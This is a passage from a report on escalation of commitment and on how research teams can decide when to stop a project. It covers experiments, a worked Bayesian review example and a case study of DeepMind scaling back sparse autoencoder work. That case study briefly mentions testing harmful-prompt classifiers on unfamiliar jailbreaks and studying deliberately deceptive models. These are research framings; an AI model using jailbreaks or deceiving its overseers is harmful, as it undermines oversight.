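The effect of affirmation was large (d = 0.94), but the two groups had only 18 and 20 people. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 1.6, so the true effect could be modest or very large. In the much larger replication of Staw's experiment by Dhanda and colleagues, people who had chosen the failing division gave it only $8.41 million without any affirmation, so affirmation may have reduced a bias in Sivanathan's students that most people in that situation don't have.

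In another of these experiments, students who scored high on a self-esteem questionnaire gave the failing division $9.27 million, compared with $11.52 million for those who scored low. But the researchers could not assign self-esteem, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

The third experiment is the most useful for managers because it shows that praise can backfire. Sivanathan and colleagues had 84 students choose a job candidate, who then performed poorly. Praising the students' creativity reduced the time and resources they committed to the new employee, but praising their decision-making ability increased them. The researchers' explanation is that praising people for a skill they have just used badly draws attention to the failure and gives them more to justify.

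The two kinds of praise differed less than this suggests. When 23 other students rated each ability's relevance to the hiring task, decision-making scored 6.27 and creativity 5.54, a difference that narrowly missed significance. Still, the warning fits an older experiment that Sabel describes. Barton and colleagues told participants that an initial investment had shown good judgement, and those participants then put more money into the project as it was failing.

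Gollwitzer, Wicklund and Hilton (1982) found an apparently contrary result. They asked people committed to an identity such as journalist or guitarist to write an essay presenting themselves favourably in that role. People who were allowed to finish the essay were later more willing to admit past mistakes in the same field than those the experimenters had interrupted. Here, affirming the relevant ability apparently helped. This may be because these people described their own strengths instead of hearing praise from someone else, or because admitting an old mistake is easier than abandoning a current investment.

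A research manager might therefore avoid telling someone whose project has just failed that she has an excellent eye for promising ideas. Telling her that the result won't be held against her is probably safer. Heng and colleagues' assurance about the superior's opinion and the threat reduction that worked for Simonson and Staw were both of this kind.

Even when affirmation gets people to stop, it may do so for the wrong reason. Vohs and colleagues first asked 52 adults to imagine having to give up an important personal goal. Those who had written about their top value said they would find it easier than those who had written about a less important one (3.17 versus 2.85 on a five-point scale). In later experiments with real tasks, people who affirmed their values and then failed became less motivated and performed worse, even on a new task related to the first. The researchers concluded that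 affirmation had made people take the failure to heart, so they felt less capable of pursuing their goals.

That would be a poor outcome for a research group, which wants the researcher to think less of the method without thinking less of herself or, worse, putting less effort into her next project.

Some of the wider evidence on self-affirmation is also disputed. A well-known 2010 study reported that a 15-minute exercise greatly narrowed the gender gap in science performance. But *Can Short Psychological Interventions Affect Educational Performance*, a reanalysis of the original data, found that women had not improved and that the gap had narrowed because men did worse.

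Reassurance about failure can also encourage persistence. Cronin, Erkens and colleagues (2020), in *How Controlling Failure Perceptions Affects Performance*, ran a field experiment at 20 Brazilian distributorships of a direct sales company. Workers received either a message that failure need not reflect on their ability or a plain summary of the company's history. When the economy worsened, those who had received the reassurance were more likely to keep up their effort. A sales company wants that persistence, but a lab that tells its researchers only that failure is nothing to be ashamed of may also encourage them to persist with a failing agenda.

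### Awards for stopping

Rewarding people for ending a project at the right time sends a clearer message. Sabel reports that some companies already do something similar. The games developer Supercell opens a bottle of champagne for every failure, and Coca-Cola has an award that stresses the importance of "killing zombies", meaning products that don't work.

Sabel and two co-authors tested such awards in an online experiment with 264 people. As of May 2025, a journal had asked them to revise the paper. Participants managed a budget at an imaginary robot company and chose between a safer project and a riskier one with a higher expected return. Those who chose the riskier project later learned that it was doing badly and needed more money. Stopping was the better choice, because their expected performance pay was $3.00 if they invested the money elsewhere and $2.66 if they continued.

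One group had no award. The other two could win a "Courage Award" by starting the risky project and then stopping it once failure was imminent. The rules were the same, but the award celebrated the courage to take risks in one group and the courage to stop the project in the other. The award was worth only 10 cents, and the researchers adjusted the returns so that stopping paid the same in every group.

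| | Chose the riskier project | Average recommendation to continue (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| No award | 47% | 63 |
| Award emphasising risk | 73% | 53 |
| Award emphasising stopping | 74% | 44 |

Only the award for stopping significantly reduced people's willingness to continue. Both awards made people feel safer about admitting failure. The award for taking risks also made them feel safer about experimenting, and people who felt that way were more inclined to keep going.

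The second column of figures is harder to interpret because it includes only the 165 people who chose the riskier project. The awards attracted more people to that project, and the newcomers may have been more cautious by nature and readier to quit. If the stopping award had no effect on the 47% who would have chosen the project anyway, they would still average 63, and the other 27% would have to average only about 11 to bring the whole group down to 44. That seems implausibly low, so the award probably changed some people's decisions, though perhaps by less than the full 19 points.

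Anyone who continued had to decide again after more bad news, and at that stage the awards made no detectable difference. If a lab's award works the same way, it will mostly help people who are ready to stop at the first clear sign of trouble.

The experiment also can't show whether such an award makes people abandon good projects, because every risky project in it was failing. A lab could reduce this danger by giving the award only when a project was worth trying at the start and ended because it met its stopping condition. Otherwise, a researcher could win the award by starting an exciting project and quitting when it became tedious.

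### Finding a use for what is left

Stopping may also be easier if the work doesn't go to waste. In 1996 Hal Arkes, one of the two researchers behind the airline study, tested this with a story about a company developing cloth for camping tents. The project is 90% complete when a rival starts selling a tent that is lighter, cheaper and more durable. Some participants read that if the company abandoned its tent, it could sell the cloth for scrap. Others read that it could sell the cloth at the same price to a roofer, who would make it into a waterproof cover.

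In the original study of 55 people, 88% wanted to finish the tent when the cloth would become scrap, compared with 66% when the roofer could use it. A person who cared only about the company's money would have made the same choice in both cases.

Zhu and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, repeated this study and two others with 659 people, after reviewers had approved their plan. The effect in the tent story was in the same direction but much smaller. They measured it with w, a statistic for differences between proportions, and found 0.09, compared with 0.23 in the original study. A w of 0.1 is usually called small. With groups of equal size, 0.09 means a gap of about 9 percentage points at most. The confidence interval ran from 0.00 to 0.17, so the true effect may be close to zero.

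Participants nevertheless rated minimising waste as the most important reason for their choice about the tent. People can sincerely care about waste without being much affected by whether a roofer wants the leftovers. A similar story, about replacing an obsolete tax program, had no detectable effect in the replication. But the two versions of that story didn't differ in how wasteful they seemed to participants, so it was a poor test of whether wastefulness affects people's choices.

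A research team can usually salvage something, such as a test set, or training code that might save the next team a month. MIRI considered carrying theories and insights from its 2017 programme into later plans in a different form. Listing these things before a review takes little time, and the replication suggests it might make stopping slightly easier.

More practically, the list also makes the forward-looking comparison more accurate. However, code and data differ from the tent cloth because a team can often share them without ending the project. The test set therefore counts in favour of stopping only to the extent that waiting three months would make it less useful to others, as it would if another group needed it next month and the team was too busy with the detector to prepare it.

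Salvaging work from a project that is being stopped can also become a way of continuing it. A team that plans to spend two weeks tidying up its code may still be adding features three months later. The clean-up needs its own deadline, and preferably a named person who wants the result.

### What people carry into the next project

How one project went can influence a researcher's decisions about the next. Nickel and colleagues describe two experiments with 121 people in which Ku found that those who had felt regret after escalating in one task escalated less in the next. Nickel and colleagues also cite 2011 work by Shepherd and others as a sign that failure may offer an opportunity to learn.

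People can learn the wrong lesson from a mistake. In Nickel and colleagues' experiments with innovation managers, regret partly explained why earlier mistakes affected the next project. Managers expected more regret about continuing that project if they had wrongly continued an earlier one, and more about dropping it if they had wrongly dropped an earlier one. How much this changed their later decisions depended on the person. For example, among managers who had wrongly dropped a project, those who focused strongly on potential gains escalated more.

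A researcher who regrets dropping her last project could write down the evidence for her current one separately and check whether the two projects are similar in any way that matters.

Negative evidence can also fail to reduce the fear of dropping a good project. Nickel and colleagues summarise two experiments with 328 people in which Sarangee and colleagues gave participants increasingly negative information about a project. As the information worsened, participants expected to feel more regret about continuing and became less committed, but the regret they expected to feel about dropping the project stayed the same.

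More bad results may therefore do little to calm a researcher who worries that she is about to abandon something great. She could make the decision less final by recording what would justify reopening the project, such as a model ten times larger or a cheaper source of labelled examples. She should store the code and a short account of what failed with that record, so that somebody else could pick up the work. This would take about an afternoon, so she loses little if those conditions never arise.

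## Deciding at a review whether to continue

At a review, a team has to estimate what continuing would achieve and compare it with the best alternative. The arithmetic takes a few minutes, but the answer often depends on one or two uncertain numbers, and much of the value of a review comes from identifying them. Most good reasons to persist with a struggling project belong in the comparison as future gains or losses. The evidence that people generally wait too long to quit is only suggestive.

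### The steps of a review

1. List what continuing still costs, such as months of work and computing time, and leave out everything already spent.
2. Name the best alternative, in enough detail that someone could start on it next week.
3. For both options, estimate the chance of success and the value of success over the same period.
4. Go through the past work and keep only what changes one of those estimates. A missed milestone lowers the chance of success, for example, and a finished data set shortens the remaining work.
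5. Write down the decision, the estimates behind it, and what result would reverse it.

The third step is the most prone to bias. The students in Arkes and Blumer's study rated the plane more likely to succeed when the company had already put money into it, so the team should start from any probability it wrote down before the work began. Teams overestimate alternatives too, because nobody has found their bugs yet. If the team has a record of past projects that it gave a 35% chance, it can check how many of them worked.

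### A worked example

A researcher is developing a training method that should make language models more honest. Finishing it would take another six months and produce a result worth 10 units if the method works, or nothing if it doesn't. Her best alternative needs one month of preparation and five months of work, and has a 35% chance of a result worth 6. Both options fill the same six months, and switching is worth

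0.35 × 6 = 2.1 units.

She originally gave the method a 50% chance of working, and it has now missed three milestones. She thinks a method that works would miss each milestone half the time, since code has bugs and research is slow, while one that doesn't work would miss 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each miss multiplies the odds that the method works by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The table assumes six months of work remained at each stage and shows what she should have decided.

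| Milestones missed | Chance that the method works | Value of continuing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0 units | Continue |
| 1 | 36% | 3.6 units | Continue |
| 2 | 24% | 2.4 units | Continue |
| 3 | 15% | 1.5 units | Switch |

She was right to carry on after the first two misses, and she should switch after the third. The break-even point is a 21% chance of success, because 0.21 × 10 = 2.1. The months she has already spent affect the decision only by changing the project's chance of success.

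### What the answer depends on

This table changes one assumption at a time and gives the number of misses after which she should switch.

| Assumption | Switch after |
|---|---|
| Original example | 3 misses |
| She started at 30% instead of 50% | 1 miss |
| She started at 80% instead of 50% | 5 misses |
| Success is worth 20 units instead of 10 | 4 misses |
| The alternative has a 50% chance instead of 35% | 2 misses |
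| A working method misses 20% of milestones instead of 50% | 1 miss |
| A working method misses 80% of milestones instead of 50% | 12 misses |

The last two rows make the most difference. If the milestones were so ambitious that even a good method would usually miss them, missing them is only weak evidence against the method. A researcher who has an excuse for every miss is in effect claiming that her project belongs in the last row. She might be right, but then she should be able to explain why she set those milestones. It's much better to estimate how often a good method would miss them before any results are in.

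The calculation also treats the three misses as independent. If one bug caused all of them, they count as roughly one miss, and the method still has about a 36% chance of success.

The decision also depends on how much work is left. The alternative yields 2.1/6 = 0.35 units per month. If she needed only two more months after the third miss, finishing would be worth about 1.5 units, compared with 0.7 for two months on the alternative, so she should continue. If she needed more than about four months, she should switch.

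Finally, she doesn't have to commit to all six months at once. She could work for one more month and see whether she reaches the fourth milestone. The chance that she does is

0.15 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.16.

Reaching the target would raise the chance that the method works to 46%, which makes the remaining five months worth 4.6 units, compared with 1.75 for five months on the alternative. The extra month therefore gains her about 0.16 × (4.6 − 1.75), or 0.45 units, while a month on the alternative would gain her 0.35. One more month is narrowly worthwhile, although committing to six isn't. If she misses the target again, the same calculation gives a gain of about 0.2 units for a further month, which is less than 0.35, so she should stop.

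A short extension can be reasonable even when the project as a whole no longer is, as long as the team redoes its estimates before each extension.

### Reasons to persist that concern the future

A researcher who changes direction loses some of her expertise. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Hill and colleagues found that the impact of scientists' work declines as they move further from their past focus, which they called the pivot penalty. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer praised the data but thought the paper had neglected the benefits of pivoting. They also suggested other explanations for the decline, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. Scientists who change field may also differ from those who stay, for instance because their old line of work was no longer productive.

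The penalty comes after the decision, so it belongs in the estimate for the alternative. In the worked example, continuing after three misses becomes the better choice if the move cuts the alternative's chance of success from 35% to below about 24%. A drop that large might happen if she moved from training language models to proving theorems, but it seems unlikely if she moved between two ways of training honest models, since she would keep most of her skills and code.

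Some projects are also worth continuing at long odds because success would be so valuable. The anonymous forum post *Reconsidering the Celebration of Project Cancellations* points out that a project with a 20% chance of transformative success can be a good bet, even though it will usually look like a failure early on. In the worked example, raising the value of success tenfold, from 10 units to 100, justifies four more misses before switching (seven instead of three), provided that the milestones are informative. The value of a breakthrough is also easy to exaggerate.

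Past investment can be good evidence about the future. The economists McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, quoted in Gwern's essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, argue that the amount already invested is irrelevant to a rational decision only in the special case where the chance of finishing in the next period, given that you haven't finished yet, never changes.

Suppose a researcher is looking for a bug that is equally likely to be in any of ten places, and each place takes a week to check. She has a 10% chance of finding it in the first week. After seven fruitless weeks, she has a one in three chance of finding it in the eighth. If she continues because she has already put in seven weeks, she is making the right choice, but her reason should be that only three places are left. If there was an even chance from the start that the bug wasn't in any of the ten places, her chance of finding it rises only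 from 5% in the first week to about 8% in the eighth. In this report's worked example, the chance falls with each miss, so more past work is a reason to stop.

McAfee and his co-authors add that people with little time left are less able to recover what they put into starting something new. A researcher whose contract ends in three months has little to gain from an alternative that takes six.

Gwern also argues that persistence helps people learn. Someone who always switches to a better-looking option seldom finds out what any option is worth. The essay imagines a program that avoids sunk-cost reasoning perfectly but is too optimistic about new projects. It never finishes anything, because a better opportunity always seems to come along. A bias towards finishing could partly correct for that optimism, although correcting the estimates themselves would be better. The evidence that persistence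 helps people learn is indirect. Gwern cites studies in which people over 60 resisted sunk-cost reasoning better than college students did, as you'd expect if persistence mainly benefits people with a lot to learn. But older people may simply have learned to make better decisions.

Continuing a project can also protect a researcher's reputation. Gwern notes that people may see someone who drops a commitment as disloyal or insincere, and a researcher who abandons three joint projects in a row may struggle to find collaborators for a fourth. This is a future harm, even though it depends on her past decisions. However, it falls mainly on her, so a funder deciding what is best for the field should give it less weight than she does.

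### When a field needs someone to hold out

If every researcher makes the same sensible calculation from the same evidence, they will all drop an idea at the same time. This could be bad for the field even if each of them is right about the idea's chances.

Suppose ten teams are in the position of the researcher in the worked example, and nine have already moved to the alternative. Each has an independent 35% chance of success, and a second success would add nothing. The chance that at least one of the nine succeeds is already

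1 − 0.65⁹ = 0.979, or 97.9%.

A tenth team would raise it to 98.7%, a gain worth about 0.04 units. If that team stays with the old method, it contributes 1.5 units on average. This is an ordinary forward-looking comparison in which the value of the alternative depends on how many people are already working on it. It justifies one or two teams staying with the old method, but not all ten.

Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, used a formal model to study how scientific communities continue to pursue several approaches. He found that they can do so if scientists receive limited information or hold extreme beliefs. Either condition can help a community, but when both are present, the scientists never settle on the truth. He concluded that a field needs diversity for long enough to avoid discarding a good theory too soon, but not forever.

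*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* extends the idea to other groups and includes individual inertia, a reluctance to change what one is doing, among the mechanisms that can help. A researcher who escalates might therefore help her field by accident. But Wu and O'Connor (2023) warn in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that mechanisms that produce diversity can also do harm by delaying agreement on theories that work.

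The standard historical example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, but his method was unsuitable for detecting the bacteria involved. According to the usual story, his study led researchers to abandon the bacterial theory for about 30 years, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered the bacterium that causes most ulcers.

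*Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) analysed papers from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already largely stopped pursuing bacteria as a cause of ulcers. Earlier scientists had proposed the wrong microbes, and others couldn't reproduce their results. Treatments that reduced stomach acid also seemed to work. The bacterial hypothesis was abandoned prematurely, but this case doesn't show that one widely read study can mislead a whole field. Radomski and colleagues suspect that other historical examples of a single study doing so may be hard to find.

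An alignment researcher who wants to use this argument should first check how many other people are still working on her approach. If there are 50, the field doesn't need her to persist.

### Honouring past effort for its own sake

Some philosophers argue that past effort can itself be a reason to continue. Thomas Kelly argued in 2004 that what people do now can affect whether earlier sacrifices were in vain, and that caring about this isn't necessarily irrational. Ryan Doody has argued that people can reasonably want others to be able to tell a good story about their lives, and that abandoning a project may reveal that they chose badly.

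Kelly argues that past work can itself be a reason to continue. If a researcher cares about redeeming the two years a colleague spent on a method, she would have a stronger reason to finish it if the colleague had spent longer, even if its prospects were the same. Doody's argument is partly forward-looking, because it concerns how others will see her.

Both arguments concern whether a person is irrational, and a person can be rational while pursuing something that her funder isn't paying for. If she wants to give weight to past effort, she can add it to the comparison explicitly. In the worked example, redeeming the earlier work would have to be worth more than about 0.6 units for her to continue after three misses. Seeing that number might help her decide whether she cares that much. Continuing would redeem the work only if the method succeeded, which is unlikely. Publishing a careful account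 of why the method failed might also redeem some of it.

### Evidence for stopping sooner

The most direct evidence that people persist too long comes from *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016), an experiment on real-life decisions. Levitt set up a website where people struggling with a decision could flip a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making a change, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, and tails meant keeping things as they were. He analysed 22,511 tosses and surveyed people two and six months later.

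For important decisions, people whose coin toss came up in favor of a change were 11 percentage points more likely to make it than people whose toss came up against it. Because the toss was random, Levitt could use it to estimate the effect of the change itself. After two months the effect on happiness was not statistically significant, but after six months, people who had made an important change because of the coin were happier by about one standard deviation. If these people had been undecided and good at judging their options, the change should have made no difference on average. Levitt took the result as a sign that people are too cautious about major changes, and he repeated that conclusion in the abstract of the version he published in 2021.

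There are reasons to be careful with this result. The participants were mostly fans of Levitt's popular work who were willing to let a coin help them make a major decision, and tended to be young, male and highly educated. Levitt received 13,935 replies to the two-month survey but only 8,159 to the six-month survey, partly because the study ended before some participants were due to get the second one.

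The method also magnifies small errors. Only about 11 in 100 people changed course because of the coin, so Levitt divided the difference in happiness between the heads and tails groups by 0.11. If a bias made the heads group appear 0.1 points happier, it would add about 0.9 points to the estimated effect. Levitt looked for the most worrying bias, that happy people who got heads would be especially likely to reply, and found no sign of it. He also asked participants' friends and relatives how happy the participants were. He had too few answers from them to check the causal result, and he called his findings "merely suggestive".

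Levitt's findings are even less conclusive when applied to research. He measured how happy people were, and a researcher who drops a difficult project could be happier without helping her field. At most, his study gives a weak reason to switch when a review finds little difference between continuing and switching. It has little bearing when one option is clearly better.

Some people worry that effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, have become too willing to quit projects. *Reconsidering the Celebration of Project Cancellations* notes that readers gave 538 points to a post announcing the closure of an aid policy organisation. The organisation seemed to be building relationships in a field where results take years. The author was unsure whether closing it was wrong, but feared that the community was starting to treat early setbacks as decisive, including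 in AI safety.

A commenter from AIM, which helps people start new charities, disagreed and said that founders still keep weak projects going too long. He thought that in a group of six charities after two years, closing the worst two and moving their staff and money to the best two would do far more good. That would close a third of the charities, about twice the share of AIM's charities that actually closed. The author replied that the money might be worth moving, but the staff would often take popular jobs that equally talented people would have filled anyway.

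Neither side had measured what happened to the charities that closed or to those that continued. The 538 points are also weak evidence, because readers may have been rewarding candour about a failure rather than the decision to quit. The exchange is more useful as a reminder that reviewers should ask who would use the freed money and time, and for what.

### Google DeepMind's review of sparse autoencoders

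In March 2025, a Google DeepMind team working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, published an unusually detailed account of why it was moving away from a method it had invested in heavily.

A language model represents each word or part of a word in a text as a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each list from a few entries in a large dictionary. Researchers hoped each entry, called a latent, would correspond to a concept people could understand.

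Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were eventually going to help with something as hard as detecting deception, they should already make something new possible. They tested this on a practical task, identifying prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, with weights learned from labelled examples.

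The team trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts of a different kind, including unfamiliar jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safety training). They expected the linear probe to do well on familiar prompts, but thought a classifier using only a few meaningful latents might do better on new ones, because it would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

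The opposite happened. The linear probe scored about 0.999 on the new prompts. This score is the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Classifiers that used a single latent did much worse and couldn't fit even the training data. Those that used about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the probe on new ones.

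The autoencoders also seemed to lose relevant information. A probe trained on an autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's numbers scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts, which means it ranked about one pair in 20 in the wrong order, compared with about one in 1,000 for the ordinary probe.

After their first disappointing results, Smith and colleagues suspected they had trained the autoencoders on the wrong kind of text. They tried several ways of training them on conversations, but these closed only about half the gap. Looking for faults only after a bad result would tend to favour the autoencoders. They still did worse, which makes the negative result more convincing.

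The autoencoders helped the team find a flaw in the data, but the comparison didn't measure this benefit. While inspecting the latents, the team noticed one that responded to question marks, and discovered that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They removed this clue from the data, which presumably helped the linear probe as well.

Smith and colleagues did not think this result alone justified a change of direction. In hindsight, they weren't sure that even a perfect autoencoder should have beaten the probe. But other researchers had recently found similar problems when they used autoencoders to make models forget information or to steer their behaviour. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues also compared autoencoders with simpler classifiers in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They found that the simpler methods could match several of the autoencoders' apparent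 advantages, including spotting flaws in data.

Weak evidence can add up, as the missed milestones do in the worked example. If each negative result were 1.5 times as likely when autoencoders won't become a major advance as when they will, four independent negative results would lower a 50% chance of a major advance to about 16%.

The results were not completely independent, since two of the DeepMind authors, Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on Kantamneni's paper. But the researchers don't seem to have been looking for a negative result. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni's team wrote that "we really wanted SAEs to win" and that promising early gains kept disappearing when they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

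The DeepMind post also gives reasons to continue. Fundamental flaws are very hard to tell from fixable ones, and a small change to the training method had recently brought substantial progress on two known problems. Autoencoders might still help researchers investigate mysterious behaviour in a model when they don't know what to look for. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that latents often break down into smaller concepts, such as "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", but they also thought autoencoders could still be useful.

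The team decided to do less research on improving autoencoders for the time being, while keeping them as a tool. It said it would instead explore other work, including comparing different versions of a model and studying models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive. It said it might return to improving autoencoders if an especially important and tractable research direction emerged, or if there was significant progress on the method's main problems.

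This covers most of the steps of a good review, but it doesn't estimate how likely the alternatives were to succeed. The post makes a good case that autoencoders had become less promising, but an outsider can't tell from it whether the new projects were better.

Later results have been more favourable to autoencoders. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports that they can outperform simple baselines at steering a model's behaviour, a task on which one of the earlier studies found they performed poorly. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that autoencoders may be worse than other methods when researchers already know which concept they want to act on, but are especially good at revealing concepts nobody had thought to look for. This fits the DeepMind team's own experience, in which the autoencoders did worse at detecting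 harmful intent but revealed the question marks.

These results don't show that the team was wrong to move on in 2025, because that also depends on what its researchers achieved with the time this freed up. Other groups kept working on autoencoders, so the field could still learn more about them without the team's full attention.

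## Having someone else judge the project

The estimates in a review usually come from the person who thinks most highly of the project. A lab can instead give the decision to someone else, ask them for advice, or require the researcher to explain her decision to an audience. Banks seem to recognise bad loans sooner when new people take over. Outside advisers help only under fairly specific conditions, and the best-known finding about accountability has failed to replicate.

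These practices would work for different reasons. A new decision-maker has no earlier choice to defend and may never have liked the idea much. An adviser gives a second opinion, but someone else still has to act on it. Accountability leaves the decision with the researcher, in the hope that she will reason more carefully if she expects to have to explain it.

### A new decision-maker

When a bank expects a borrower not to repay, it sets aside money, called a provision, to cover the loss. If it gives up on collecting, it writes the loan off. An executive who approved the loan may be tempted to delay both steps. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 California banks over nine years and found that turnover among senior managers predicted both provisions and write-offs. Neither predicted turnover, so banks weren't simply replacing executives over losses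 already in the accounts.

The study examined decisions about real money, which is rare in this literature. But a board may replace executives because it senses trouble before it shows up in the accounts. New executives also have a selfish motive to recognise losses early, because they can blame their predecessors. The study therefore can't show that they wrote off the right loans. A new research project lead has a similar motive, because people will blame the founder if the project fails in the first month after the handover, but will blame the new lead if it fails in the second year.

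Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions for the Management*, gave an imaginary decision to 123 employees of an engineering firm, all with managerial experience. This is the older experiment on praise that Sabel describes. The managers read that either they or their predecessor had authorised $100,000 to win a sale. The company had spent $60,000, and the customer now seemed likely to choose a competitor. They could keep the other $40,000 or spend it for a 20% chance of earning back the whole $100,000. Spending it was a bad bet, because it would return an average of only

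0.20 × $100,000 = $20,000.

Some managers also read that the original decision had shown good judgement, and others read that it had shown poor judgement and could be seen as a disaster. The table shows how many chose to spend the $40,000.

| | Manager made the first decision | Predecessor made the first decision |
|---|---|---|
| Good judgement | 21 of 31 (68%) | 11 of 28 (39%) |
| Poor judgement | 9 of 29 (31%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

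Overall, 50% of the managers who had made the first decision continued, compared with 45% of those who had inherited it. Replacing the manager would have helped after praise, but if anything made things worse after criticism. Dunegan and colleagues suggested keeping the original managers and presenting disappointing results to them in a negative light. Researchers at a lab that did this might soon stop reporting disappointing results.

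The wording of the options also differed. Managers who read the praise could "save" $40,000 by stopping, while those who read the criticism had to "accept a loss" of $60,000. The experiment can't separate the effect of this wording from the effect of the praise or criticism.

The managers also gave the lowest chance of success at which they would spend the money. The break-even point was 40%, if winning the customer had no further value. Managers who had inherited the decision averaged 41% after praise and 40% after criticism, while those who had made it averaged 29% and 49%. The managers who inherited the decision were therefore about right on average, and praise or criticism hardly changed their answers. But individual answers varied widely, and nearly half of this group still took the bad bet.

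Changing the decision-maker can also have side effects. *Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) found that in commercial lending, closer monitoring and a change of lender both reduced escalation. However, when the bank might intervene, some lenders resisted giving a borrower a worse risk rating and increased their commitment to that borrower, which McNamara and colleagues call "intervention avoidance".

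A research team would have the same incentive to report optimistically if its lab sent in a reviewer only when the team reported trouble. The lab could instead review every project on dates fixed in advance, so that a team's reports would not affect when it was reviewed.

Someone new brought in to judge a project may not be as detached as she seems. Loh, Coyte and Cheng (2019), in *Is a fresh pair of eyes always better?*, cite work by Gunia and colleagues in which people were more willing to escalate an investment when they felt a connection to the person who had started it. They also cite Brüggen and Luft, who found that initial costs can be understated more when different people make the first investment and the later funding decision. A lab that separates these decisions should therefore check its proposals more carefully.

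Boulding's team's earlier experiments with executives favoured bringing in a new decision-maker, but the team later found an advantage in keeping the old one. According to Loh and colleagues, this advantage appeared when managers used real-option analysis, which treats each stage of a project as buying the right, but not the obligation, to continue. The one-month extension in the previous section works this way. The person who asked for it may be best placed to interpret the result, provided she wrote down beforehand what would make her stop.

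### An outside adviser

A colleague who reads a draft will probably notice the missing baseline and the confusing graph, but she may not notice that the project should end, because nobody asked her about that. *The Efficacy of Third-Party Consultation in Preventing Managerial Escalation of Commitment* (Kadous and Sedor, 2004) reports two experiments in which consultants were unlikely to make good recommendations about continuing a project unless this was their assigned purpose. They need that purpose in mind when they first see the accounts, because it affects how they organise and remember the information. Extra effort probably won't make up for having read the accounts with the wrong purpose.

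A researcher who wants to know whether to continue a project should ask the reviewer that question before sending any material. "Should I spend the next six months on this or on the alternative?" is a better request than "Any comments?"

An adviser may also see the problem and keep quiet. Loh and colleagues asked 160 accounting students to imagine reviewing a company's project to develop a graphics processor. The project was late and had serious design faults, and another investment would earn more, but the project manager had decided to continue. Half played an employee from outside the project, and half a consultant from another firm. Some had only to check that the manager had followed procedures, while others also had to tell top management about any concerns.

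Asking the employees for concerns made them less inclined to disagree with the project manager and less willing to meet top management about the decision. It made no difference to the external consultants. Loh and colleagues suggest that the request made the employees more conscious of the harm they might do to a colleague.

The students had no real colleagues to protect, so loyalty could have a stronger effect in an actual lab. It could also have a weaker one, since researchers are used to criticising each other's work.

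This result doesn't necessarily contradict the advice to give reviewers a clear purpose, because the two studies tested different things. Kadous and Sedor tested whether consultants would recognise a failing project, while Loh and colleagues made the failure obvious and measured whether people would speak up. A lab could address both problems by asking an outsider directly whether the project should continue. If it has to use an insider, it could require a written recommendation on every project, so that writing "stop" is part of the job and doesn't single anyone out.

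People inside the project can also encourage others to continue when they should stop. Nickel and colleagues summarise two experiments by Kier and others, published in 2022, in which team recommendations made people more likely to persist with losing projects. One had 261 participants, and the other had 216 who made 36 decisions each. The effect was stronger among experienced entrepreneurs and those who like to keep moving, and weaker among those who prefer to assess their options.

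A research leader who asks her students whether to continue a project may be asking people whose theses depend on the answer. They know more about the project than any outsider, so she should rely on them for the facts, but it would be wise to get the recommendation from someone whose work doesn't depend on it.

### Explaining the decision to an audience

Process accountability means being judged on how you made a decision, and outcome accountability means being judged on how it turned out. Outcome accountability can give people a good reason to escalate. Suppose a researcher's current method has a 15% chance of working, and her manager cares only about whether it works. If she stops, she has no chance of pleasing the manager, so it is in her interest to continue even if another project would be much better for the lab.

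Process accountability means judging a researcher on how she made a decision rather than on how it turned out. It should remove the incentive to continue a failing project, because a well-reasoned decision to stop counts in her favour. It may also make her look harder for weaknesses in her own case, since somebody else will be looking for them. Simonson and Staw's results fit this theory. People who expected to explain how they had decided put less into a losing project, while people judged on the outcome tended to put in more.

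In 2021 another team published two attempts to reproduce these results. They had originally planned to build on the results by studying how the two kinds of accountability combine. Their first experiment followed the original materials and procedure as closely as possible but didn't reproduce the effects. In the second, they used more participants and a stronger form of accountability, and again found no effect of either kind of accountability.

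Moser, Wolff and Soucek argue in *Process Accountability as a De-Escalation Technique* that process accountability needs time to work. People who expect to justify a decision want to gather information first, and they may have to continue the project to get it. The benefit should therefore appear only after several rounds of bad news.

They tested this with 76 students who played a manager mentoring a trainee. At each of eight stages, the students could read reports about him, most of them negative, and then keep, dismiss or transfer him. One group read that they had chosen the trainee themselves. A second group read the same and also expected to explain their decisions to a committee of experts. A third group read that a committee had chosen him, and they did not have to explain their decisions.

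Students who had chosen the trainee and didn't have to explain their decisions persisted longest, and the differences were clearer at later stages. But the main tests either compared this group with the other two combined or ranked all three. Students who hadn't chosen the trainee gave up on him sooner anyway, so these tests can't show how much accountability contributed. Many students had also let the trainee go before the later stages, which removed them from the comparison, so the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable.

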